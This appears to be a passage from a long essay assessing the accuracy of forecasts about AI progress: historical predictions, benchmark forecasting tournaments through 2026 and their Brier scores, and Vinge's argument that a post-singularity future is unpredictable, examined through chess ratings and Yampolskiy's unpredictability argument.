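The groups do differ, but some are tiny. Only six futurists and six "others" made predictions after 2000. The difference also doesn't show that any group is more accurate. The correction removed the evidence that experts are no better than laymen, but it didn't provide evidence that they are better.

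Much of the rest held up. Armstrong still found that every group except the "others" favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and the number of years they expected to wait. This is further evidence against the Maes-Garreau law, which implies that older people should name nearer dates. The six predictions from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of doing so, that would happen about one time in 64, so the early forecasters probably were unusually optimistic.

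AI Impacts also compared public statements with seven surveys of similar people. Three surveys gave dates 7 to 23 years later than the statements, three gave dates within the expected range, and one gave a date two years earlier. AI Impacts estimates a typical gap of around a decade. The gap could be much smaller, since there were so few comparisons, or larger, because the dataset would record 2060 for a person who publicly agrees that AI will exist by 2060 but privately expects it by 2040.

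### The records of individual forecasters

The early optimists were experts in the field. Herbert Simon had helped to write a program that proved theorems in logic, and Marvin Minsky co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Minsky wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. Simon's deadline passed in 1985, and Minsky's, on any normal reading of "generation", in the 1990s.

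Both men got quick, clear feedback from their programs, but only on logic, algebra and games. They assumed that similar methods would work for seeing a chair or understanding a story, and had no experience from which they could have learned otherwise. Like the auditor, they were skilled at one task and, because of that, confident about another.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined an even earlier case. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop expected ten men to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues found the plan careful and its reasoning sensible for 1955. They contrast it with a 1965 attack on AI by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no training in the subject and compared it to alchemy. Dreyfus correctly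 predicted that the optimism would fade, and correctly named the ambiguity of language as a major obstacle. (He went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limits.)

A sensible reader at the time should have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, but that reader would have been wrong. Two of the other cases concern the nature of AI rather than its date: the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program could behave like a person without understanding anything, and Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. From all five cases, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that experts are generally overconfident, that models do better than unaided judgement, and that every kind of prediction should be stated with more uncertainty. They also repeated the claim that experts and laymen make similar forecasts, two years before Grace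 found the error, but the case studies don't depend on that claim.

Vinge's predicted period of 2005 to 2030 has not yet ended. He gave exact years in his 1993 essay partly to answer the writer Charles Platt, who had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge was less careful in the essay's abstract, where he wrote that the technological means would exist "within thirty years", a period that ended in 2023.

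Vinge relied mainly on the trend in hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which is almost the same window as his. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the first gap takes about 15 years and the second about 50. If superhuman AI arrives by 2030, Vinge will deserve credit for a forecast that many people considered absurd for most of the time since he made it. It would still be one success in a field where so many people named dates that some were bound to be right.

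Kurzweil has a much longer record. He extends trends in the price of computing and compares the result with estimates of the brain's computing capacity. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, and has a $20,000 bet on it, with written rules, against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. His date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a calculation in *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimates that one brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, and all of humanity roughly 10²⁶. By the mid-2040s he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ operations per second, and the world to spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. That would buy 10³⁵ operations per second, a billion times his estimate for humanity.

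Kurzweil chose the multiple of a billion, and nothing in his calculation requires it. He expected machines to equal all human brains combined in the early 2030s, but didn't consider that change profound enough to count as the Singularity. His date therefore depends on the threshold he chose as well as on the trend, and neither can be used to predict when someone will write the software.

Several people have graded Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions. For the 2014 study, nine volunteers assessed the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, divided into 172 statements. They took the statements in random order and accepted any that had come true by 2011. Of their 531 verdicts, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and they could not classify the rest. In reviews that Kurzweil commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of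 147.

Armstrong and colleagues thought Kurzweil's score of 42% was impressive, because many of the predictions were specific and looked ten years ahead. That is a matter of judgement, since nobody knows how many would have seemed obvious in 1999. They were less impressed by the gap between 42% and the roughly 90% he gave himself, which suggests that he learns little from his mistakes. When Armstrong organised a similar exercise in 2020 for the book's predictions about 2019, the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false. Even a good record on gadgets ten years ahead, which Kurzweil only partly has, would be weak evidence for a date of 2045.

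### Whether incentives push the dates one way

If experts' interests always biased their dates in the same direction and by the same amount, a reader could correct for it. Armstrong and Sotala mention one suspicion of this kind, that a researcher who predicts AI in about twenty years gets credit for working on something important but won't have to face the result during her career.

The original data counted against the idea that self-interest biases forecasts, because laymen seemed to favour the same range of dates as experts. The corrected figures fit the idea better. AGI researchers and futurists, who have the most to gain from AI seeming close, favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead, and the "others" mostly don't. But people who already expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose a career in it, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody adjusted a forecast out of self-interest.

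Forecasters get more publicity for early and confident dates. Tetlock says that a television producer will choose a pundit who predicts a coup over one who expects the status quo. This could explain why public statements tend to give earlier dates than surveys, where respondents gain no audience. The people with the most surprising opinions may also be the most eager to speak. A company raising money has a further reason to say that AGI is near.

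Others have reasons to give later dates. A university researcher who remembers how people mocked Simon may prefer to say "not in my lifetime", or give no date. A company that fears regulation may play down how close its systems are. Someone who wants governments to prepare, by contrast, may stress the earliest plausible date, because they think a warning ten years early does less harm than one a year late. A standard correction for bias therefore won't work, and the one survey in which AGI researchers gave earlier dates than they did in public would have needed a correction in the opposite direction.

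Forecasters also have little reason to find out how good they are. Tetlock and Gardner observe in *how to see the future and know it when you see it* that a famous pundit who competes against ordinary people in a forecasting tournament can at best meet expectations, and may well lose. Forecasters' customers often don't check either. During the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless, and his superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts for planning.

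Forecasters may also learn the wrong lesson from the feedback they do get. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands, so his predictions came true because he was infecting them. A forecaster who names a startling date for the singularity gets invitations and readers within days, but the date can't be checked for decades, so practice can make her better at attracting attention without making her more accurate. Weather forecasters avoid this problem because they can check their forecasts the next day. People who forecast AI can get similar feedback by also predicting AI systems' test scores for the next year and publishing their misses.

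## How recent forecasts of AI have scored

Since 2021, several groups have asked people to predict AI's results a year or more ahead and then published how far off they were. Comparing such forecasters requires a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The usual one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its simplest form it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

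In a 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is 0.84, where lower is better. If it hadn't happened, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, and the superforecasters would have scored slightly better. On average, the experts' forecast scores better if events like this happen more than about 5.5% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts. A single event can't show whether they do, so a Brier score is mainly informative as an average over many questions.

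The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on what she announces, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Announcing a probability ten percentage points too high or too low therefore worsens her score by 0.01 on average.

Forecasters usually give a range when they predict a quantity, such as a test score. If their 90% ranges are well calibrated, about one result in ten falls outside them.

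### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, and offered $5,000 in prizes per question. The two most important benchmarks were MATH, a set of math competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

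*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. On MATH, where the best system had scored 6.9% at the start, the forecasters predicted 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far into the upper tails of the forecasts. Systems also improved somewhat faster than predicted at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat more slowly at recognising images altered to fool them.

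Steinhardt also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The forecasters predicted that AI would score just over 50% on the MATH benchmark in 2025, which he found surprisingly high, but AI reached that score three years early. When his group first released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far too hard for any model.

The 50.3% result came out on the last day that counted. Had it come out a day later, the same forecasters, with the same understanding of AI, would have looked much better for 2022. Hypermind's software also stopped people from entering very wide ranges. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Samotsvety had no such limit, and it still put roughly a 75% chance on MATH scores being below 50.3% in 2026.

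Some forecasters did better in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared the results for June 2023 with forecasts from the previous summer, including his own. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two methods already published at the time would have given 74.2%.

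Some people had information that these forecasting crowds lacked. One participant commented that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had seen GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Employees of AI companies often have this advantage when forecasting a few months ahead, but they can infer much less about the 2030s from an unreleased model.

### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields made predictions and tried to change one another's minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views.

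By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. In the last row, each group counts as a single forecaster and each outcome as a yes-or-no event.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
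| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average Brier score | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Both groups scored far worse than someone who had answered 50% every time. But the four misses are closer to one big miss than to four separate ones, because better language models raised all four results.

The experts may have beaten the superforecasters on AI because they tend to expect fast progress in their own fields. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and in climate technology the experts did worse because they were too optimistic. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60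 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

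### A survey about 2025

Participants in the next test were much more optimistic. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most of the respondents who worked in AI had five years' experience or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, whereas researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey that same winter gave it a 50% chance by 2042.

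Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written together with the survey's organisers, sets the median forecasts beside the results.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research tasks, where 1 matches an expert's reference solution | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
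| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because early and late respondents' errors happened to cancel out. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had already answered was lower than that, so it was proved too low within weeks. People who answered afterwards were generally too optimistic.

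Faulty tests may partly explain the miss on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI found the result of 81% slightly puzzling and doubted that faulty problems explained it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that wrote only correct solutions might have scored no more than about 84%. Forecasters who predicted 88% may therefore have judged the models' ability correctly.

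Respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to grow two to three times a year, while actual growth was about 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Of the people who gave an 80% range for revenue, only 58% had a range that included the result, compared with 70% to 87% on the benchmarks.

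The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. All three came true, for an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%. But OpenAI had changed its rating system in April 2025, and in May the organisers still expected to declare the weapons question void. With only three questions, voiding that one would have improved the average to 0.14.

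### The panel's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel began answering questions in the summer of 2025, and several of its forecasts have since reached their deadlines or been proved wrong before them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, compares these forecasts with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts came closer, and only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, though only slightly.

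Todd forecast that the best systems would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. They scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above every group's average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most panellists thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

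The 94% on FrontierMath comes from a corrected version of the test rather than the original that people were forecasting. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) introduced the corrected set in June 2026, after errors were found in 42% of the problems. Errors in an answer key can cause a model's correct answers to be marked wrong. The correction doesn't affect the assessment of the panel, because the 40% came before it.

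Todd attributes some of his misses to expecting test scores to rise by a steady number of points. If a system scores 2% and its score doubles every six months, it will reach 32% after two years. A forecaster who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points every six months will predict only 10%. Scores can't double past 50%, so this pattern only holds early on. Todd also didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast trend and the slow one.

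Todd's ranking of the groups fits the 2022 tournament better than it fits the panel's latest answers. In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, so the superforecasters' forecast was no longer lower than the experts'. Todd writes that AI had reached the expected 3 hours in April. The Forecasting Research Institute dates the measurement to 8 May and puts it at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which means AI had passed only the public's median at that point.

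### A problem with a million-dollar prize

The gap between forecast and event was widest in mathematics, if the event really happened. Todd reports that the median researcher in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. The previous year's respondents had said 27 years, or about 2050. Researchers had therefore moved this date later, even as they moved the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier.

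Others expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) puts the experts' forecast at 60% by 2040. The panel's question was easier, though, because it also counted "substantially" assisting in a solution, as quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In late 2025, 230 Metaculus forecasters gave a 38% chance of "yes" on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, a question the user isinlor had posted in 2020.

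In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mathematicians haven't validated the proof, and Todd thinks doing so could take several years. In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same model. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, but the company warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

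If the proof holds, it will count heavily against the researchers' forecast, although their median of 2054 did not rule out 2026. Someone whose probability rose evenly to 50% over the thirty years to 2054 would have given about a 3% chance to a solution in the first two years. Todd gave a 7% chance to a solution by December 2027. His forecast will get a Brier score of 0.86 if the judges accept the proof as a solution by that date, and 0.005 if they are still waiting for referees to review it.

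### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* makes many dated claims, so its pace can be compared with that of real events. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Todd reports a later project estimate of 70–90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

The scenario came out in April 2025 and has its superhuman coder arriving 23 months later. At 65% of that pace, the coder would take 35 months to arrive, which is about March 2028. At 90% it would take about 26 months and at 70% about 33, which gives a range from the middle of 2027 to the beginning of 2028.

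The people who wrote the scenario also graded it. They chose which of its many details to count and how to combine them into a single estimate of the pace of progress, and someone else might combine them differently. Revenue, for instance, is ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was then earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year. The predictions that can be checked so far were also the easier ones. Most forecasters could agree that AI would improve quickly in 2025 and 2026, but they disagreed about whether it would then take over its own development.

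### Forecasts that ran too fast

*2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review of published forecasts, found that predictions for 2025 made in the preceding two years mostly overestimated AI progress. Its author warns that people who expect a lot of progress in the near future are more likely to make striking predictions about it. The surveys avoid this problem by asking everyone the same questions, which is probably why they underestimated progress instead.

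Company leaders have made some of the boldest claims. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic said that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's code, and a company that makes a coding model presumably uses it more than most. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expect in six months takes six to eighteen months. The rule has limited use for longer forecasts. For a claim that AGI is three years away, it gives a range of three to nine years, and nobody has tested it on claims of that length.

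Some forecasters also expected AI to affect society sooner than it has. In the 2025 survey, some respondents thought that more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem, because AI would disrupt the job market or frighten people, but only 0.6% did. Todd notes that AI had no large effects on total output or employment by October 2026, and he and most other forecasters had correctly expected little effect.

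### From test scores to long-range dates

If people underestimate AI's test scores year after year, that is some evidence that they also put AGI too late, though it doesn't prove it. A date for AGI usually depends on an assumption about the speed of progress, and if the assumed speed is too low, the date will be too late. The errors on benchmarks were mostly underestimates, and they recurred after people had had a chance to learn from them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

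How much these benchmark results should move a forecaster's date for AGI depends on what she thinks has to happen after AI passes the tests. The panel's median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks four years after 2026 and, if AGI comes this century, to reach it twenty years after that, in 2050. The benchmark results are direct evidence about the first stage, but only indirect evidence about the second. If progress is twice as fast as she expected only on things like software tests, the first stage takes two years and AGI arrives in 2048. If everything goes twice as fast, it arrives in 2038.

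Epoch AI observes that people can expect AGI late either because they expect slow progress on benchmarks or because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards AGI. It attributes the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil to the second question. Even the tasks in RE-Bench, which was designed to track AI research, are much tidier than a real project. Erdil could therefore keep his forecast date even if every benchmark score of the past four years had surprised him.

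The forecasters may also have misjudged benchmarks more than AI. A commenter on Steinhardt's first report pointed to LAMBADA, an older language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. If scores on new tests often rise this quickly, anyone could have expected a jump on MATH without having an opinion on AGI.

Revenue is harder to dismiss as evidence, because customers pay for work they want done. The 2025 respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, yet they expected only about half of what the companies earned. But revenue doesn't show how long the remaining stage will take, because a programmer can pay a lot for an assistant that can't do her job without her. The Navier–Stokes proof would be better evidence of ability beyond the tests because it would be original research, although in a field where a finished answer can be checked line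 by line.

So far, short-range accuracy hasn't helped identify whose long-range forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This is weak evidence about AI dates, because the estimates were of risks and many of the questions used to score accuracy were about subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons. The 2025 survey is more relevant. On its benchmark questions, people who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than people who expected it by 2030. If the two groups were equally good at forecasting, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 39% of the time, so the result doesn't favour either group.

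There is very little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the Open Philanthropy review, looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, and few came with probabilities. He usually had nothing to compare them with, so he couldn't tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult or obvious. The forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders that Tetlock and his colleagues scored after 25 years are a rare exception, but they weren't about a technology that nobody had built yet.

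The record of benchmark forecasts is a good reason to distrust a date that depends on slow benchmark progress, and a reason to move other late dates somewhat earlier. I don't see how it could justify moving them by any particular number of years.

The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Those forecasts will have looked eight years ahead, which is less than the minimum for inclusion in Muehlhauser's review.

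## The argument that life after a singularity cannot be predicted

People who forecast the date of AGI can hope to improve by checking their errors and collecting better data. As a novelist, Vernor Vinge came to think that neither would help much in predicting the world after a singularity, because the forecasters would be less intelligent than whoever was making the decisions.

### A story nobody could write

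Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence researchers have raised to the human level. He then tried to write about a person whose intelligence had been raised just as far above everyone else's. The editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the words, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recalled that he had merely extrapolated technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss", in a passage that the reviewer P. Leggiere quotes.

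Writers can usually make a character look cleverer than themselves. A crime novelist chooses the murderer before inventing the clues, so the detective can solve in a minute a case that took the author months to set up. But a plan that would outwit every real government would have to work in reality, and an author who could think of one would be as good a strategist as the character.

Vinge avoided the problem by not depicting the singularity itself. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the characters in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) skip over it in suspended time. They find the Earth empty and have to work out where everyone went. For later novels, he invented a region of the galaxy where technical progress levels off after a few hundred years, so nobody there becomes too intelligent to write about.

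Vinge stated the claim in stronger and weaker forms. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". When Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, asked him what "singularity" meant, he answered that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point". Three years later he claimed only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. In slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) called what comes afterwards "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", but in 2007 he compared it to opera as imagined by a flatworm.

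The weaker form of the argument, that the future becomes harder to predict, still allows some forecasts, while the stronger form, that it becomes completely unknowable, rules out all of them. Next month's weather, for example, is less predictable than tomorrow's, but a farmer in Norway still knows not to plant in January.

### The argument in four steps

Vinge gave his reason most directly in a 2001 interview that the SF Dictionary quotes. The future would be "in some sense unknowable", he said, because "the creative impetus would not be from us". He didn't set out the argument in premises, but it can be reconstructed like this:

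1. After a singularity, minds more capable than ours will decide most of what happens.
2. To foresee a mind's particular choices, a forecaster has to be able to find those choices herself.
3. People can't find the choices of minds much more capable than their own.
4. Therefore people can't foresee what will happen.

The second and third premises imply that people can't foresee particular choices. The conclusion is broader, because it is about what will happen. An airport manager doesn't know why each passenger is travelling, but he knows roughly how many will turn up on a Friday in August. To reach the conclusion, Vinge would need to add the premise that nobody can foresee events without foreseeing the choices behind them.

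The first premise is factually the least certain. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) collects comments from thirteen of the 34 people Robin Hanson invited to discuss Vinge's idea. One of them, the physicist Michael Nielsen, doubted that the most intelligent beings would want to run everything. He noted that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that people and bacteria can each claim to be the dominant species on Earth because their interests mostly differ.

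In his replies, Vinge accepted that superhuman minds might prefer to live elsewhere, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. He worried that second- and third-rate superhumans might remain on Earth with us. Another commenter, the philosopher Max More, expected a superintelligence to need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. That would delay its effects, but if those people and companies did what it suggested, humans wouldn't keep making the important choices for long.

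If the first premise is false, the argument doesn't apply, and human affairs stay about as predictable as they are now. The remaining steps are worth testing assuming the first premise is true.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess players deal with stronger minds all the time, and their rating system measures how much stronger. If one player's Elo rating is d points above another's, her expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

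1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 400 points above her opponent should score 1/1.1, or about 0.91 points per game, which is about 91 points in a hundred games. With a gap of 800 points, she should score about 0.99 points per game.

A weak player watching a game can be quite sure that the stronger of the two players will win, even if he can't predict all of that player's moves. If he has a 40% chance of guessing each move, his chance of guessing all of them in a game of 40 moves is less than one in a quadrillion.

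In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky used chess to explain what it means to believe someone is more intelligent. He plays too badly to tell Garry Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster, so he would guess the same move for both. But he expects Kasparov to win, and can test his belief that Kasparov is better by seeing who wins. The inability to foresee a more capable mind's particular choices is now known as Vingean unpredictability. In Yudkowsky's account, we can still foresee the result.

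He also distinguishes it from the unpredictability of dice. If a computer replaced Kasparov and picked moves at random, using the exact probabilities the spectator had assigned to them, the spectator would be just as uncertain about the next move, but the computer would soon be losing. A surprising move by Kasparov suggests that his position is better than it looks, while a surprising move by the computer is probably a blunder.

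A 2016 match illustrates both points. AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, it made a move that it estimated a human expert would choose about once in 10,000 times. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won that game and the match, 4–1. Lee had expected to win by at least that margin himself. Although he knew the rules and the goal of the game, he misjudged the program's strength because he relied on games it had played five months earlier.

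The obvious objection is that the world differs from chess, where the rules are known, both players want to give checkmate, and thousands of past games show how strong each player is. There is no such record of a superintelligence competing against governments. And a forecaster who doesn't know a superintelligence's goals learns very little from being told that it will achieve them.

A chess player knows the rules, so she can at least recognise checkmate when she sees it. Yudkowsky himself gives a good example of what happens when people don't know the rules. In an entry for the website Arbital, he asks how someone in the tenth century would expect people in the twentieth to cool their houses. That person might suggest moving somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room. They wouldn't think of an air conditioner, and even with the complete blueprint they wouldn't expect it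 to produce cold air, because it relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody had discovered yet.

The chess example shows that a result can be predictable even when the moves leading to it are not, which refutes the idea that events can be foreseen only by predicting choices. It doesn't show that anyone knows enough about the world after a singularity to predict who would prevail, or even what kind of contest it would be.

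### Whether predicting a mind requires matching it

The second premise also has exceptions. Any adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better, and an opponent could often work out where it had to move. In chess, a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will recapture when queens are exchanged. People can also predict an expert's actions if the expert explains them in advance, as when a surgeon tells a patient who knows nothing about surgery what the operation will involve. If a superintelligence announced its plans and people had good reason to believe it, they could foresee choices that they could never have found themselves.

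In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tries to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do to achieve its goals, even if they know what the goals are. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as intelligent as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

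Yampolskiy's short proof shows only that a person could not predict *every* decision. A forecaster who was right 99 times out of 100 would be consistent with that result. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction is possible, and says that his result limits how good it can be.

The inference that anyone who can predict a system's decision could also make that decision herself does not account for how she predicts it. She may predict it correctly by running a copy of the system on the same problem, without being any more intelligent. In Yampolskiy's defence, she would then be relying on a mind as capable as the one she was predicting, and she would need to run the copy faster than the original to get the answer in time.

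The result matters more to engineers than to forecasters. A power grid engineer can't accept a controller that surprises her once in a hundred decisions if one of those surprises could cause a blackout. But an economist who correctly predicted 99% of a superintelligence's decisions would be an exceptionally good forecaster.

### Whether more capable minds are beyond understanding

Hanson disagreed with Vinge most about the third premise. Vinge compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people can use language to describe minds very unlike their own. He saw little reason to think that the concepts needed to understand a superhuman mind could not be explained to us. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, argued similarly that people can in principle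 carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, so a more powerful mind would differ from ours as a big computer differs from a small one, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's position, only an intuition, and that he had come to find the position more plausible over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but have extraordinarily good intuition because vast numbers of simpler processes supported it. People could perhaps talk to such a mind as they talk to the head of a large organisation, whose decisions they can follow without being able to do her staff's work.

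Hanson's argument counts strongly against the claim that a superhuman world would be incomprehensible, but much less against the claim that it would be unpredictable, because explanations usually come after the event. A student can follow a proof that she could not have found herself. Nielsen noted in the same discussion that understanding something doesn't necessarily make it predictable.

Sullivan's condition, "given enough time", is also a serious one. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. Like Walsh after him, he used the example of a fast-thinking dog to show that speed alone may not be enough. Weak superhumanity is the easier case for Hanson and Sullivan, because nothing in it is beyond human thought. But if a mind thinks a million times faster than a person, a person would need about 19,000 years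 to retrace one week of its reasoning, which is too slow for forecasting even if they could understand every step.

So the third premise is probably true of many particular choices, though the goldfish comparison overstates the reason. Humans may be able to understand what more capable minds do, but they will often be too slow to find it first.

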